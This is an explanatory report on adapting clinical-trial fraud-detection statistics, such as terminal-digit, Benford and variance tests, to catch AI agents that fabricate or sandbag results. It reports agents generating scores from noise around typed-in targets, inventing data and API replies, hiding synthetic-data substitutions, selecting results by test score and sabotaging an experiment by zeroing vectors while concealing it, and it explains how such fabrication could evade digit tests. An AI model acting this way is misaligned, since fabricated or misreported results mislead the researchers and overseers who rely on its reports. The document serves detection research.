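# Detecting fabricated or sandbagged outputs from AI agents with statistical tests from clinical-trial monitoring

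## Trial-site fraud, dishonest AI agents and the tests in question

Central statistical monitoring checks a clinical trial's data while the trial is still running. Statisticians pool the data from all participating hospitals and look for hospitals whose numbers differ from the rest. They mostly look for misunderstandings, faulty equipment and careless record-keeping, but the same search can reveal fraud because people tend to invent measurements badly. Their last digits follow unlikely patterns, their values are too close together, or two quantities that should rise and fall together do not. AI systems now run experiments and write up the results with little supervision, and some report results that no experiment produced. The question is whether the tests used in trials could flag these systems, as well as systems that deliberately score below their ability. No published study appears to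 have run the whole set of tests on AI systems, so the evidence has to come from research on trials, invented data and the behaviour of language models.

### A clinic and an agent

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study, or ESPS2, tested aspirin and a second anti-clotting drug in 7,040 patients at 60 hospitals between 1989 and 1995. One centre, #2013, enrolled 438 of those patients. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reports that pulse rates and systolic blood pressures in the centre's records hardly varied between patients or from one visit to the next. The centre also reported very few side effects, and its patients seemed to take their pills with unusual regularity. These odd patterns gave the study team reason to investigate, and it carried out a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992 and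 an audit the following January. In June 1993 an analysis of blood samples confirmed the fraud, because the drug concentrations did not fit the prescribed doses. Tests of plasma proteins then indicated that all the centre's samples were mixtures of blood from a few individuals. Most of the patients existed, but they had never received the drugs.

The second case comes from *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial coding agents a topic in computer science and left them to devise an idea, run the experiments and write a paper. One agent, Kimi Code, wrote up a method for adapting an image-recognition model to unfamiliar pictures and reported its scores on standard benchmarks. Its program never measured those scores, but generated the result of each run by drawing random numbers around target values typed in beforehand. In *FABSCORE*, Chen,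 Zhao and colleagues found the same trick in a conference submission with an AI system as its main author. The submission reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5, where success meant reaching a goal within a set number of steps. Its evaluation script started from a fixed 0.85 and added random noise.

Here, an AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code execution. A run is an agent's single attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final report. The execution log records the commands the agent ran and the outputs they returned. Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's ability on a test.

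Here, fabrication means reporting data or results that were never obtained, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Chen and colleagues define it more broadly, counting any conflict between a paper and its code, including programming mistakes. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, separate fabrication from misattribution, where the agent did produce the number but reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. They labelled 256 numerical claims by hand and found that roughly four in five of the unsupported ones were misattributed. A misattributed number has the digits and scatter of a real result because it came from a real computation, so a test for invented data is unlikely to flag it.

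### Why visits miss invented data

A multi-centre trial is one experiment run at many hospitals or clinics, called sites, because no single hospital has enough suitable patients. All the sites follow the same protocol. A sponsor, usually a drug company or a public body, is responsible for the quality of the data.

For decades, sponsors checked that quality mainly by visiting trial sites. The FDA's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013), guidance from the American drug regulator, describes companies visiting every site of a major trial every four to eight weeks. They did so partly because they believed the regulator preferred frequent visits with a check of every data item. Academic groups visited far less often, and some large heart-attack trials had no regular visits, yet regulators and doctors relied on their results.

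Site visits catch copying errors and missing consent forms. They are poorly suited to detecting invented data because the monitor compares the trial's form with the hospital's own record, and an investigator who makes up a blood pressure can write it in both. The monitor also sees only one site at a time, which *Bayesian central statistical monitoring using finite mixture models in multicenter clinical trials* describes as a crucial limitation of the traditional approach. Forty systolic pressures between 138 and 142 look unremarkable individually and stand out only when compared with readings from other hospitals, where similar patients range from 110 to 180.

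In *The Role of Biostatistics in the Prevention, Detection and Treatment of Fraud*, Buyse, George and colleagues (1999) complained that statisticians had reacted little to well-publicised frauds and argued that the profession should help to prevent and detect them. More than a decade later, Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, wrote programs to look for digit preference, weekend visit dates, odd correlations and extreme variances, and noted that few people had tried such checks on data from real trials. The FDA's 2013 guidance then encouraged sponsors to do more of their monitoring centrally. It cited several publications suggesting that central checks may detect fabrication more readily than site visits do, and a review of one international trial in which central checks could have identified over 90% of what the site visits found. The 90%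 figure is weak evidence about fraud detection because it leaves out whatever the site visits missed.

Early central monitoring relied on a few simple indicators per site. Later systems run many tests on every variable and combine the results. *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* (Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach through 24 papers. It also reports that sponsors do not routinely publish what their checks find, so it is hard to judge how well the method works in ordinary use. *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2025), written by staff of CluePoints, which sells monitoring software, gives some figures. Across 786 studies, the company's system raised nearly 30,000 signals on continuous variables such as blood pressure, and reviewers judged 32% of them to be real issues, counting sloppiness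 and fraud together.

### What ICH E6(R3) asks of sponsors

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, publishes the E6 guideline on good clinical practice. The 1996 version allowed sponsors to rely entirely on central monitoring only in exceptional circumstances. The third revision, in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), removes that restriction and allows central monitoring to complement site visits, reduce them or replace them. The revision's principles and first annex took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the FDA issued its final version that September (Galio, 2026, *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*).

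Under the guideline, monitoring should identify missing and inconsistent values, outliers, "unexpected lack of variability" and potential data manipulation. It should also examine the range, consistency and variability of data within and across sites. The guideline doesn't specify any tests or thresholds, so the sponsor chooses the statistics.

### The statistical terms, with one example

Suppose a site uses an electronic monitor that shows blood pressure to the nearest unit, so each last digit from 0 to 9 should come up about equally often. The site sends in 20 readings, and seven of them end in 0 when only about two should.

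To judge whether seven zeros is unusual, a statistician works out how the count would vary if the site were honest. With a one-in-ten chance of a zero for each reading, an honest site gets no zeros 12% of the time, one zero 27% of the time and two zeros 29% of the time, with higher counts increasingly unlikely. These outcomes and their probabilities form the null distribution. The p-value is the total probability of outcomes at least as extreme as the observed one. Here that is the chance of seven or more zeros, which is 0.0024, or about one in 420.

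A small p-value means that honest data would seldom look like this. The p-value is not the probability that the site is honest, which also depends on how common dishonesty is. The share of flagged sites that are dishonest is called the positive predictive value, and it can be low even for a good test.

The statistician picks a threshold for the count, such as flagging any site with five or more readings that end in 0. An honest site is flagged 4.3% of the time, which is the false positive rate. Suppose dishonest sites make up their readings and end 30% of them in 0. Such a site is flagged 76% of the time, which is the test's sensitivity. Raising the threshold to seven cuts the false positive rate to 0.24% but lowers sensitivity to 39%. Every test in the following sections involves this trade-off between false positives and sensitivity.

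The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the test ranks a random fabricated case above a random genuine one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the zeros above, the AUROC is about 0.95, which is high, but the test still misses six in ten fabricated cases at the stricter threshold.

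### Carrying the method over to AI agents

The parts of a trial have fairly natural counterparts when an organisation gives tasks to AI agents and collects their reports.

| In a clinical trial | With AI agents |
|---|---|
| Site | A model, or a single run |
| Patient | Task |
| Measurement | Reported number |
| The other sites | Other models or runs on the same tasks (the reference group) |
| Hospital record | Execution log |
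| Sponsor | The organisation that sets the tasks and uses the results |

In the first row, either a model or a run can be treated as the equivalent of a site. If each model is a site, a statistician can collect data on it over hundreds of tasks, but there may be only a few models to compare. If each run is a site, there can be as many sites as the budget allows, but each provides little data.

AI agents are easier to compare than hospitals in one respect, because an evaluator can give every agent the same tasks. Hospitals' data can differ without fraud because their patients differ. The most atypical centre in ESPS2, for example, was innocent and had enrolled older and sicker people. Agents still differ in ability, though, so a model that is much better than its peers will also look atypical.

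The comparison is weaker on independence. Sixty investigators in 13 countries are unlikely to share a habit of inventing data, but sixty runs of one model come from the same trained network, so a fault in one run is likely to appear in many.

### Three conditions

The method works only if invented data show a different pattern from measured data. There is good evidence that they do when people invent them. De Viron and colleagues cite both experiments and real trial data in support of the old suspicion that plausible data are extremely hard to make up. The CluePoints authors explain that someone falsifying data tries to avoid outliers and keep the averages believable, but struggles to reproduce the variation between patients and across visits. An agent may not have this difficulty. A language model that types out numbers directly might leave the same signs as a person, but the two agents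 described above called a random-number generator, and the last digits of its output would pass almost any digit test. The agents did choose the centre and width of the noise themselves, so a detectable pattern might remain there.

Most of the reference group must also be genuine. The tests flag sites that differ from the rest, so they can miss a fault that many sites share. De Viron and colleagues warn that atypical data may escape detection once more than about 20% of the data are contaminated. An audit by Zhang and colleagues offers a rough comparison for AI agents. Among 39 papers per agent, the results or settings in the paper did not match the agent's own files in 5% of papers by Codex, 31% by Claude Code and 77% by Kimi Code. Not every mismatch is a fabrication, and the agents used models from early 2026. Still, if a statistician compared one Kimi Code paper with the agent's other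 papers, most of that reference group would probably be unreliable.

Finally, the tests require enough data, both in total and from each source. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method only in trials with at least five sites, and in their simulations it gained power with more patients and more visits. Continuous measurements were more informative than yes-or-no answers. Centre #2013 supplied 3,543 patient visits, each with several measurements. By contrast, Chen and colleagues extracted 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers, or about 48 per paper, drawn from different tables and in different units. One report will often be too short to test, so investigators will have to pool the numbers from many runs of the same agent.

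### Why sandbagging is a different problem

All of this assumes that the data contain an invented number, but sandbagging need not involve one. An agent that could answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly might choose to answer only 60 correctly and report a score of 60. The report would be true, the execution log would match it, and an independent grader would arrive at the same score. A test of last digits would have no fabrication to detect.

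A reader would wrongly infer that 60 is the best the agent can do. To challenge that inference, a statistician needs some idea of what the agent would have scored had it tried, which no execution log records. Comparison with other models helps only a little, since a weak model and a strong model holding back can get the same total. Any evidence has to come from the individual answers: which questions the agent got wrong, whether it missed easy ones while solving hard ones, and whether it was wrong more often than blind guessing would be. An agent that fails deliberately must still choose its wrong answers, and making those choices look natural may be as hard as fabricating a realistic column of blood pressures.

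## How AI agents come to report results they did not obtain

A sandbagged score accurately reports a deliberately poor effort. A false report can arise in several ways. The model may have typed the number without running anything, or written code that generates fake data or has the answer hard-coded. The number may also be real but come from another experiment, or be the best of many attempts, with the rest left out of the report. These processes leave different traces, and some leave none that a test of digits could detect.

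### Numbers typed by the model

A language model that writes a number as it writes any other word is the closest counterpart to a clinician who fills in a form from imagination. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave agents built on seven models 33 research tasks in which admitting failure was the only correct response, and found outright misconduct in 36 of 231 runs. One task was to turn a laboratory notebook, with some details marked as missing, into a procedure for making copper nanoparticles. An agent running Kimi supplied a solvent and a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, and said they came from a literature check. In another task, an agent running Qwen had no key for an online service it was supposed to use, so it wrote the service's reply itself, including a message number and usage figures.

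Tests designed to detect numbers invented by people are most likely to work on numbers a model types itself, because these can reflect its preference for certain digits. The tests need many numbers, though, and a single speed of 4,000 is weak evidence of fabrication because genuine protocols often use round speeds. Some false reports contain no measurements to test. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent, controlled only by its prompt, that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification.

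### Numbers produced by a program

An agent that can run code can use a random-number generator to fabricate data. One task set by Yang and colleagues was to analyze machine sensor data, but the data file contained only nine column headings. An agent running Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that did not exist and drew up a maintenance schedule for them. The script that generated the readings looked like an ordinary data-preparation step.

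Digit tests are little use against sensor readings that a model fabricates with a random-number routine, but the model still has to write the code and choose which quantities vary together. Simple code draws each column separately, so vibration would not rise with rotation speed as it might in a real pump. It would also leave out sensor drift and dropouts. Programmers tend to fix the seed, the number from which the routine starts, and two supposedly separate experiments that share the same code and seed will contain identical noise.

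A program with hard-coded results contains the outcome itself. The simplest such program prints the same score on every run, and the lack of variation reveals the fabrication. In the Kimi Code paper on image recognition, described earlier, the program added noise to typed-in targets. Zhang and colleagues found that the published results matched those targets almost exactly, and that several of the paper's analyses had no supporting code or logs.

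Noise of this kind can still differ from real sampling noise. Suppose an agent claims to have tested a method on a fresh set of 1,000 questions in each run. Chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points when accuracy is 85%, and about 0.7 points when it is 95%. A program that adds the same noise at every accuracy level will not reproduce this difference. A score on 1,000 questions must also be a multiple of 0.1%, so 85.37% is impossible, but a random-number routine can return it unless the program rounds the result. An agent that simulated the individual answers would avoid both mistakes.

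### Synthetic data in two research systems

Nihar Shah's group at Carnegie Mellon University has run the most careful experiments on undisclosed substitutions. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research task through to a finished paper. They invented the task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, the rule might be that a row must have exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

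The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems peeked at the test answers. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score 80% or 70%, so a score well above that would need explaining. The researchers ran each system 20 times.

They found no peeking, but both agents sometimes used partial or synthetic data. One Agent Laboratory run scored 71% against a ceiling of 70% because it had used only part of the data. In another, the agent made its own dataset and justified this in the logs as a way to speed up training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in five of its 20 runs. Three of those reported 100% accuracy, one reported 97.5%, and one reported 80.3%, just above its 80% ceiling. Its papers also sometimes omitted the substitution.

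A known ceiling on the score is an excellent check, since a perfect score on labels with 30% errors is almost impossible without access to the answers. The check still failed to detect Agent Laboratory's synthetic dataset, on which the system scored an unremarkable 66%. It is also unavailable in most research, where nobody knows the ceiling in advance.

In May 2026 several outlets reported that AI research tools make up data. The reports concern this 2025 paper, not a newer study. Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces part of a *Science* news item about a talk that Shah gave in Vancouver on 6 May. According to the item, the team had already posted the results as a preprint. *AI科研智能体违反科研诚信准则* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese version of the story, dates the preprint to 20 December 2025, which is probably the date of a revision, since the first version appeared in September. NDTV's *New Study Claims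 AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper supports the weaker claim that the systems sometimes swapped in easier data without disclosing it.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

The October 2026 study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, which found that most unsupported numbers were misattributed, took its material from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*. In that benchmark, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. An AI judge graded every submission four times, and only 21 of the 135 passed its integrity check. The failures were mostly mismatches between the paper and the work. Submissions failed 52% of the criteria on whether the code did what the paper described, 38% of those on whether numbers could be traced, and 1% of those on hard-coded values.

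The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions by hand. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries in the agent's result files, and could search further. Forty-five were extraction errors or settings. Of the other 211, the annotators traced 158 to the right result, matched 47 only to a different experiment, metric or run, and could not find six. After weighting for how they had drawn the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. They did not call even the six missing numbers invented, because an agent may quote a value from the literature, or calculate one while writing and never save it.

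Some of the mix-ups are easy to understand. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as its new method's. A third reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the only match for that number was a log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds.

That third match may well be a coincidence, which points to a weakness in the 81% figure. An agent's files contain so many numbers that a wrong one will usually match something. When the researchers added seven to the last decimal place of the numbers in their development papers, 88% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. Among the unsupported numbers, 47 of 53 (89%) had a match, so pure invention could have produced much the same split. The comparison is rough because the altered values stayed close to real ones, and a baseline score credited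 to a new method is hard to explain by chance. Even so, the misattributed group probably includes some invented numbers.

To deal with such coincidences, the researchers wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It certifies a number only if the match is good enough and is better than the matches for up to ten slightly altered values. Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications. However, the program certified only about 23% of the results in papers held back for the final check, and most of the others were traceable too, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of fabrication.

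A misattributed number has ordinary digits but may look out of place. A baseline score credited to the new method can appear twice in one table, and a standard deviation listed in a column of averages may be far smaller than the values around it.

### Real results chosen after the fact

An agent can also mislead with numbers that are real and correctly labelled. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and the other to find no such link. Both had to use defensible methods. The first agent reported a small association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported an effect close to zero (p = 0.855). Neither analysis contained false numbers, but the agents had made different choices about whom to include and what to adjust for.

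AI research systems can select results automatically. Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both score their own experiments and carry the best ones forward. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores. A sound procedure would make the same choices after the reversal, because choosing by test score inflates the reported score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the rate rose from 1% to 10%.

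Selecting the best run changes the distribution of reported scores. If scores vary normally between runs, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a set of these best scores has only about 0.6 times the usual spread. A test for too little variation might detect this if the statistician knows what spread to expect from unselected runs. Repeating the experiment is a simpler check, since the score should fall back toward the mean.

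Agents do not always select results in their own favour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents began with marketable claims and then dropped them for negative results. Seven of eleven respondents had expected the agent to cherry-pick.

### How much the logs and code add

All of this is hard to notice from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues tested this with a language model as auditor. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. The faults were choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results by test score.

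| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| Paper, logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did no better than chance. Adding logs and code helped a great deal, although it still flagged three in ten sound projects. The improvement may be somewhat overstated. Leaks and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted examples, and for leaks they edited the logs to match. An agent that wanted to hide a leak would be less likely to record it in the logs. The audit looked for faulty methods, so its results may not apply to invented numbers.

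### Error, reward-seeking and intent

An agent can report the same false number for different reasons. It may make an error, such as losing track of which result belongs where. It may be reward-seeking, which means it does what its training or instructions favour, usually finishing the task, regardless of whether the report is true. A false report is intentional deception only if the agent has information that the claim is false and makes it in order to mislead.

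Simple errors should help an agent's method about as often as they hurt it. If an agent misplaced 47 numbers without regard to which result they favored, 33 or more would favor its method less than 1% of the time. A lopsided count would still not prove intent, because an agent that double-checks only its disappointing numbers will also produce one.

Reward-seeking should change with the pressure on the agent. Yang and colleagues tested this with tasks that had empty or inadequate data. Their standard prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure. Under that prompt, agents completed the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs and hid this in 13 of them. Without those instructions, they still used synthetic data in 35 of 63 runs but hid it in only two. Each set of 63 runs repeated the same 21 combinations of model and task three times, so it provides less evidence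 than 63 independent runs would. Even so, the instructions seem to have affected whether agents disclosed the synthetic data much more than whether they used it.

Evidence of intent has to come from what the agent wrote and did along the way. For instance, an agent running Gemini had to estimate how much advertising raised sales at a firm that set its advertising budget from the previous month's sales. In a code comment, the agent considered a remedy for this circularity, but it then used a simpler method and claimed a return of about 1,099%. The comment shows that the agent had noticed the problem, though not that it meant to deceive. Hiding the fault, or denying it when asked, would be stronger evidence of intent.

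Laboratories have begun to publish such cases, but they do not count invented results separately. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases from 2026 in which agents knowingly acted against their users' wishes. Twenty-one come from the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. METR grades 25 as involving both overreach and deception. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs. The catalogue includes only cases that someone found and chose to publish, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur.

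The clearest example of concealment comes from a 2026 case study by Anthropic, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment it was working on. The experiment called for vectors, or lists of numbers, that would remove something from a model's internal activity. Gemini replaced them with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. It invented no numbers, so any measurements from the run would have had ordinary digits and scatter. Comparing them with measurements from the untreated model might have revealed the change, because subtracting zeros has no effect.

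## Digit tests

A digit test counts how often each digit appears, regardless of what the numbers measure. The terminal-digit test checks whether all ten digits appear about equally often as the last recorded digit. The Benford test checks whether 1 appears far more often than 9 as the first digit. Both take seconds to run, and digit tests have helped investigators expose invented data. But when researchers tried both tests on data that psychologists had made up for an experiment, neither could pick out the fabricated data.

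### The terminal-digit test

*Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution*, from the US Office of Research Integrity, explains the reasoning behind the test. Laboratories often record counts to more digits than they could reproduce. Three counts of radioactivity from one preparation might be 5179, 5118 and 5134. The 51 reflects the sample, but the last two digits are close to random, so in a large set of counts each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the final place about a tenth of the time. Someone who invents a count has to choose plausible first digits but tends to give the last ones little thought.

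To run the test, a statistician tallies the last digits of n numbers and compares each tally O with the expected count E, which is n/10. The differences go into one total over the ten digits:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If all ten digits are equally likely, this chi-square total averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. Suppose that among 100 blood pressures, 22 end in 0, 14 end in 5 and 8 end in each of the other digits. The zeros contribute 12²/10 = 14.4, the fives 1.6 and the other eight digits 0.4 each, for a total of 19.2. Equally likely digits would give a total that large about 2% of the time.

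By a common rule of thumb, the test needs at least 50 numbers, five for each digit (Hartgerink, 2020, *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*). The values must also vary by several units of the last digit. If readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five such units, each digit's share stays within 0.2 percentage points of 10%. With a standard deviation of three units, the shares run from about 7% to 13%, and a large set of genuine readings would fail the test. Repeated runs of one experiment can vary too little. For example, accuracies of 85.3%, 85.4% and 85.6% are so close together that their last digits still depend on the true score.

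Honest numbers can fail the test because of how they are calculated or printed. When a benchmark has 200 questions, accuracy moves in steps of 0.5%, so a score with one decimal can only end in 0 or 5. The average of three whole-number scores, given to one decimal, can only end in 0, 3 or 7. Many programs also drop a final zero and print 0.50 as 0.5. The last printed digit is then never zero, and a file of 140 honest numbers will fail the test about four times in five. Fixing the number of decimals beforehand and restoring the missing zeros solves this problem. The test also treats every number as independent, so a baseline score that an agent copies into three tables should count once.

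### How many numbers the test needs

The number of values needed depends on how strongly the fabricator favours certain digits. Let p be the true share of each digit. The size of the departure from an even spread is

w² = Σ (p − 0.1)² / 0.1

The ten-digit test needs about n = 15.65 / w² numbers to reach 80% sensitivity (statistical power) at a 5% false positive rate. The constant comes from the chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom.

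Suppose one digit appears 20% of the time and the other nine appear 8.9% of the time each. The favoured digit adds 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1 to w² and the other nine together add 0.011, so w² = 0.111 and n = 141. If the favoured digit appears only 12% of the time, w² falls to 0.0044 and n rises to about 3,500. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the digit's excess over 10%, so halving the excess quadruples n.

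| Share of the favoured digit | w² | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.444 | 35 (the rule of thumb still asks for 50) |
| 20% | 0.111 | 140 |
| 15% | 0.028 | 560 |
| 12% | 0.0044 | 3,500 |

A statistician who names the suspect digit in advance needs fewer numbers. A test only for too many zeros needs about 70 numbers when zeros make up 20% of the digits, and about 1,500 when they make up 12%.

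Papers in Chen and colleagues' sample average about 48 numerical claims. At that rate, even if every claim is usable, the test needs three papers to detect a digit that appears 20% of the time and more than 70 to detect one that appears 12% of the time. Pooling runs also makes an overused digit harder to detect if most of the runs contain no invented results. For example, if a model invents its results in one run out of ten and uses one digit 20% of the time in those runs, that digit's share across all runs is 11%, and the test needs about 14,000 numbers to detect it.

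### The Benford test

Benford's law gives the expected share of each first digit d from 1 to 9:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

The expected shares of first digits are 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and 12.5% for 3, falling to 4.6% for 9. The pattern appears because many quantities grow or vary in proportion to their size. A quantity has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000 but grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends less time starting with 9. The test uses the same chi-square formula with E = n × P(d). With nine possible digits, the 5% threshold is 15.5.

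Benford's law holds best for quantities that have a true zero, range over several powers of ten, and have no rounding or cut-offs. Hartgerink requires a range of 1 to 1,000,000 and at least 45 numbers. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for psychology, give a range of 1 to 100,000 and ask for at least 250 numbers. The higher minimum is safer because only two numbers in a sample of 45 should start with a 9. The expected count for 9 reaches five at a sample size of about 110.

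Response times fail the range condition. Hartgerink points out that nobody reacts in under 50 milliseconds and few people take longer than 2,000. Average times vary even less, so most of them may share the same two or three first digits. Percentages stop at 100, and benchmark scores usually fall within a small part of that range. If a group of capable models scores between 70% and 99%, every score starts with 7, 8 or 9. Benford's law predicts those first digits only 15% of the time, so the test would flag every honest model in the group.

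Running times, file sizes and costs from very different tasks may cover enough powers of ten for Benford's law to apply. A fabricator can still defeat the test by inventing numbers that follow the law. In *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025), Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues develop tests for customs declarations by traders who know the pattern and imitate it, but they don't claim these tests can identify fabrication with certainty. The evidence is mixed for people who don't know the law. Crone and Green describe experiments in which the test missed meaningless random numbers that people made up, and others in which it detected invented regression coefficients.

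### What digit tests caught in people

The terminal-digit test has distinguished invented data from genuine data in real investigations. In one ORI case, a researcher's notebook contained both genuine and invented radioactivity counts. Printed tapes from the counter supported the genuine counts, while the invented ones were for spots that had never been cut out of the experimental sheets, so the machine could not have counted them. The last digits of the invented counts differed significantly from an even spread, but those of the genuine counts did not. In a second case, one column of a published table had no notebook data behind it, and investigators found the same contrast between that column and the supported ones. Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, applied two standard tests and a new one to colony counts from a radiation-biology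 laboratory, and often found p-values well below 0.001.

Cases like these can't show how often the test misses invented data, because investigators publish them when the test works and usually have other reasons to suspect fabrication before they run it. To measure how often it misses, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues paid researchers to invent data and mixed the results with genuine data. They described the experiment in a 2019 working paper, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, and Hartgerink's thesis gives the details.

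The researchers ran no digit tests in the first study because each participant supplied only summary figures. The study concerned anchoring, the tendency of a number in a question to pull people's answers towards it. Thirty-nine psychologists each invented results for four anchoring questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, giving a mean and a standard deviation for each combination of question, anchor and sex, or 32 figures in all. A spreadsheet showed them immediately whether their figures supported the required hypotheses. They could earn a $30 gift card, and the three whose fabrication was hardest to detect won $50 more. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, a large replication project.

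For the second study, 28 psychologists invented data on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may spell a different colour. Each psychologist made up 100 numbers, consisting of a mean response time and a standard deviation for each of 25 imaginary participants under each of two conditions. They each received €100, and the three best fabricators received another €100. In interviews, the psychologists explained how they had invented the data. A later Many Labs project supplied 21 genuine data sets.

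| Test | AUROC, anchoring study | AUROC, Stroop study |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal digits | not run | 0.38–0.51 |
| Benford's law | not run | 0.02–0.55 |
| Similarity of standard deviations | 0.26–0.83 | 1.0 |
| Correlations between measures | not run | 0.55–0.83 |
| Size of the claimed effect | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Too many high p-values where no effect exists | 0.50–0.52 | not run |

The terminal-digit test flagged at most two of the 28 invented data sets at the 5% level, partly because the samples were small. The researchers tested each column of 25 numbers separately, and 25 is half the rule-of-thumb minimum. With that few numbers, the test would detect a digit that appears 20% of the time only about one time in six. But all ten last digits were also about equally common when the researchers combined the invented data sets, so the psychologists as a group had no strong shared preference.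 Individual preferences for different digits could still have cancelled out.

The Benford test failed because response times don't follow Benford's law. At the 1% level it flagged the mean response times in all 28 invented data sets and in all 21 genuine ones. The AUROCs of 0.02 and 0.04 for those means show that the invented data almost always fit the law better than the genuine data, so treating a poor fit as a sign of fraud would have made the genuine data look more suspicious. The invented data fit better because their means were more widely scattered, which spread the first digits over more values.

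The variance tests check whether standard deviations are too similar. In the Stroop study, they separated invented from genuine data sets perfectly, but only by comparison with the genuine data. Every genuine data set also had a p-value below 0.01, so a fixed threshold would have flagged all of them. In the anchoring study, the planned test wrongly assumed the same variance for very different questions and reached AUROCs of only 0.26 and 0.54. Once the researchers allowed the variance to differ, the AUROCs rose to 0.76 and 0.83, and the test flagged nine of the 39 invented data sets and none of the 36 genuine ones.

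Some participants had used random-number generators, as the agents described earlier did. In the anchoring study, the 11 who used one invented less exaggerated effects. The average AUROC for effect size was 0.60 for their data and 0.80 for everyone else's. The gap was smaller for the best variance test, at 0.78 against 0.85. In the Stroop study, 19 of the 28 used a generator, and it made no consistent difference. The variance tests still scored 1.0, and the terminal-digit test did badly with or without a generator. These comparisons are weak because the groups were small and the participants chose their own methods. Still, the psychologists who used a generator had to decide how much the figures should vary.

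### Machine learning on digit frequencies

Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, obtained nearly perfect results from digits. They started with 100 real tumour samples, each with a measurement of copy number, meaning how many copies of a gene are present, for 17,156 genes. They then made 50 fake samples by each of three methods:

- Random generation drew each gene's value from between its lowest and highest real values.
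- Resampling picked each gene's value at random from the real samples.
- Imputation erased a real sample a tenth at a time and let a program predict the missing values, until none of the original values remained.

The researchers reduced every sample to 20 figures, the shares of the digits 0 to 9 in the first and second decimal places. They trained five kinds of classifier on half the samples, labelled as real or fake, and tested them on the other half, repeating this 50 times with new fakes. The best classifiers averaged 99–100% accuracy on all three kinds of fake. Calling every sample real would have scored 67%. Classifiers that used the gene measurements themselves did much worse on resampled data, where the best averaged 74%.

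The result for resampled data is surprising because every value in those fakes is a real measurement. Correlations between genes probably explain it. Tumours gain and lose long stretches of DNA, so neighbouring genes tend to have matching values, and a real sample contains the same decimals many times. Resampling breaks up these runs of matching values and gives every fake about the same average mix of digits. Consistent with this, Bradshaw and Payne found that digit frequencies varied less among their fakes than among real samples. If this explanation is right, the classifiers detected missing correlations through their effect on the digits.

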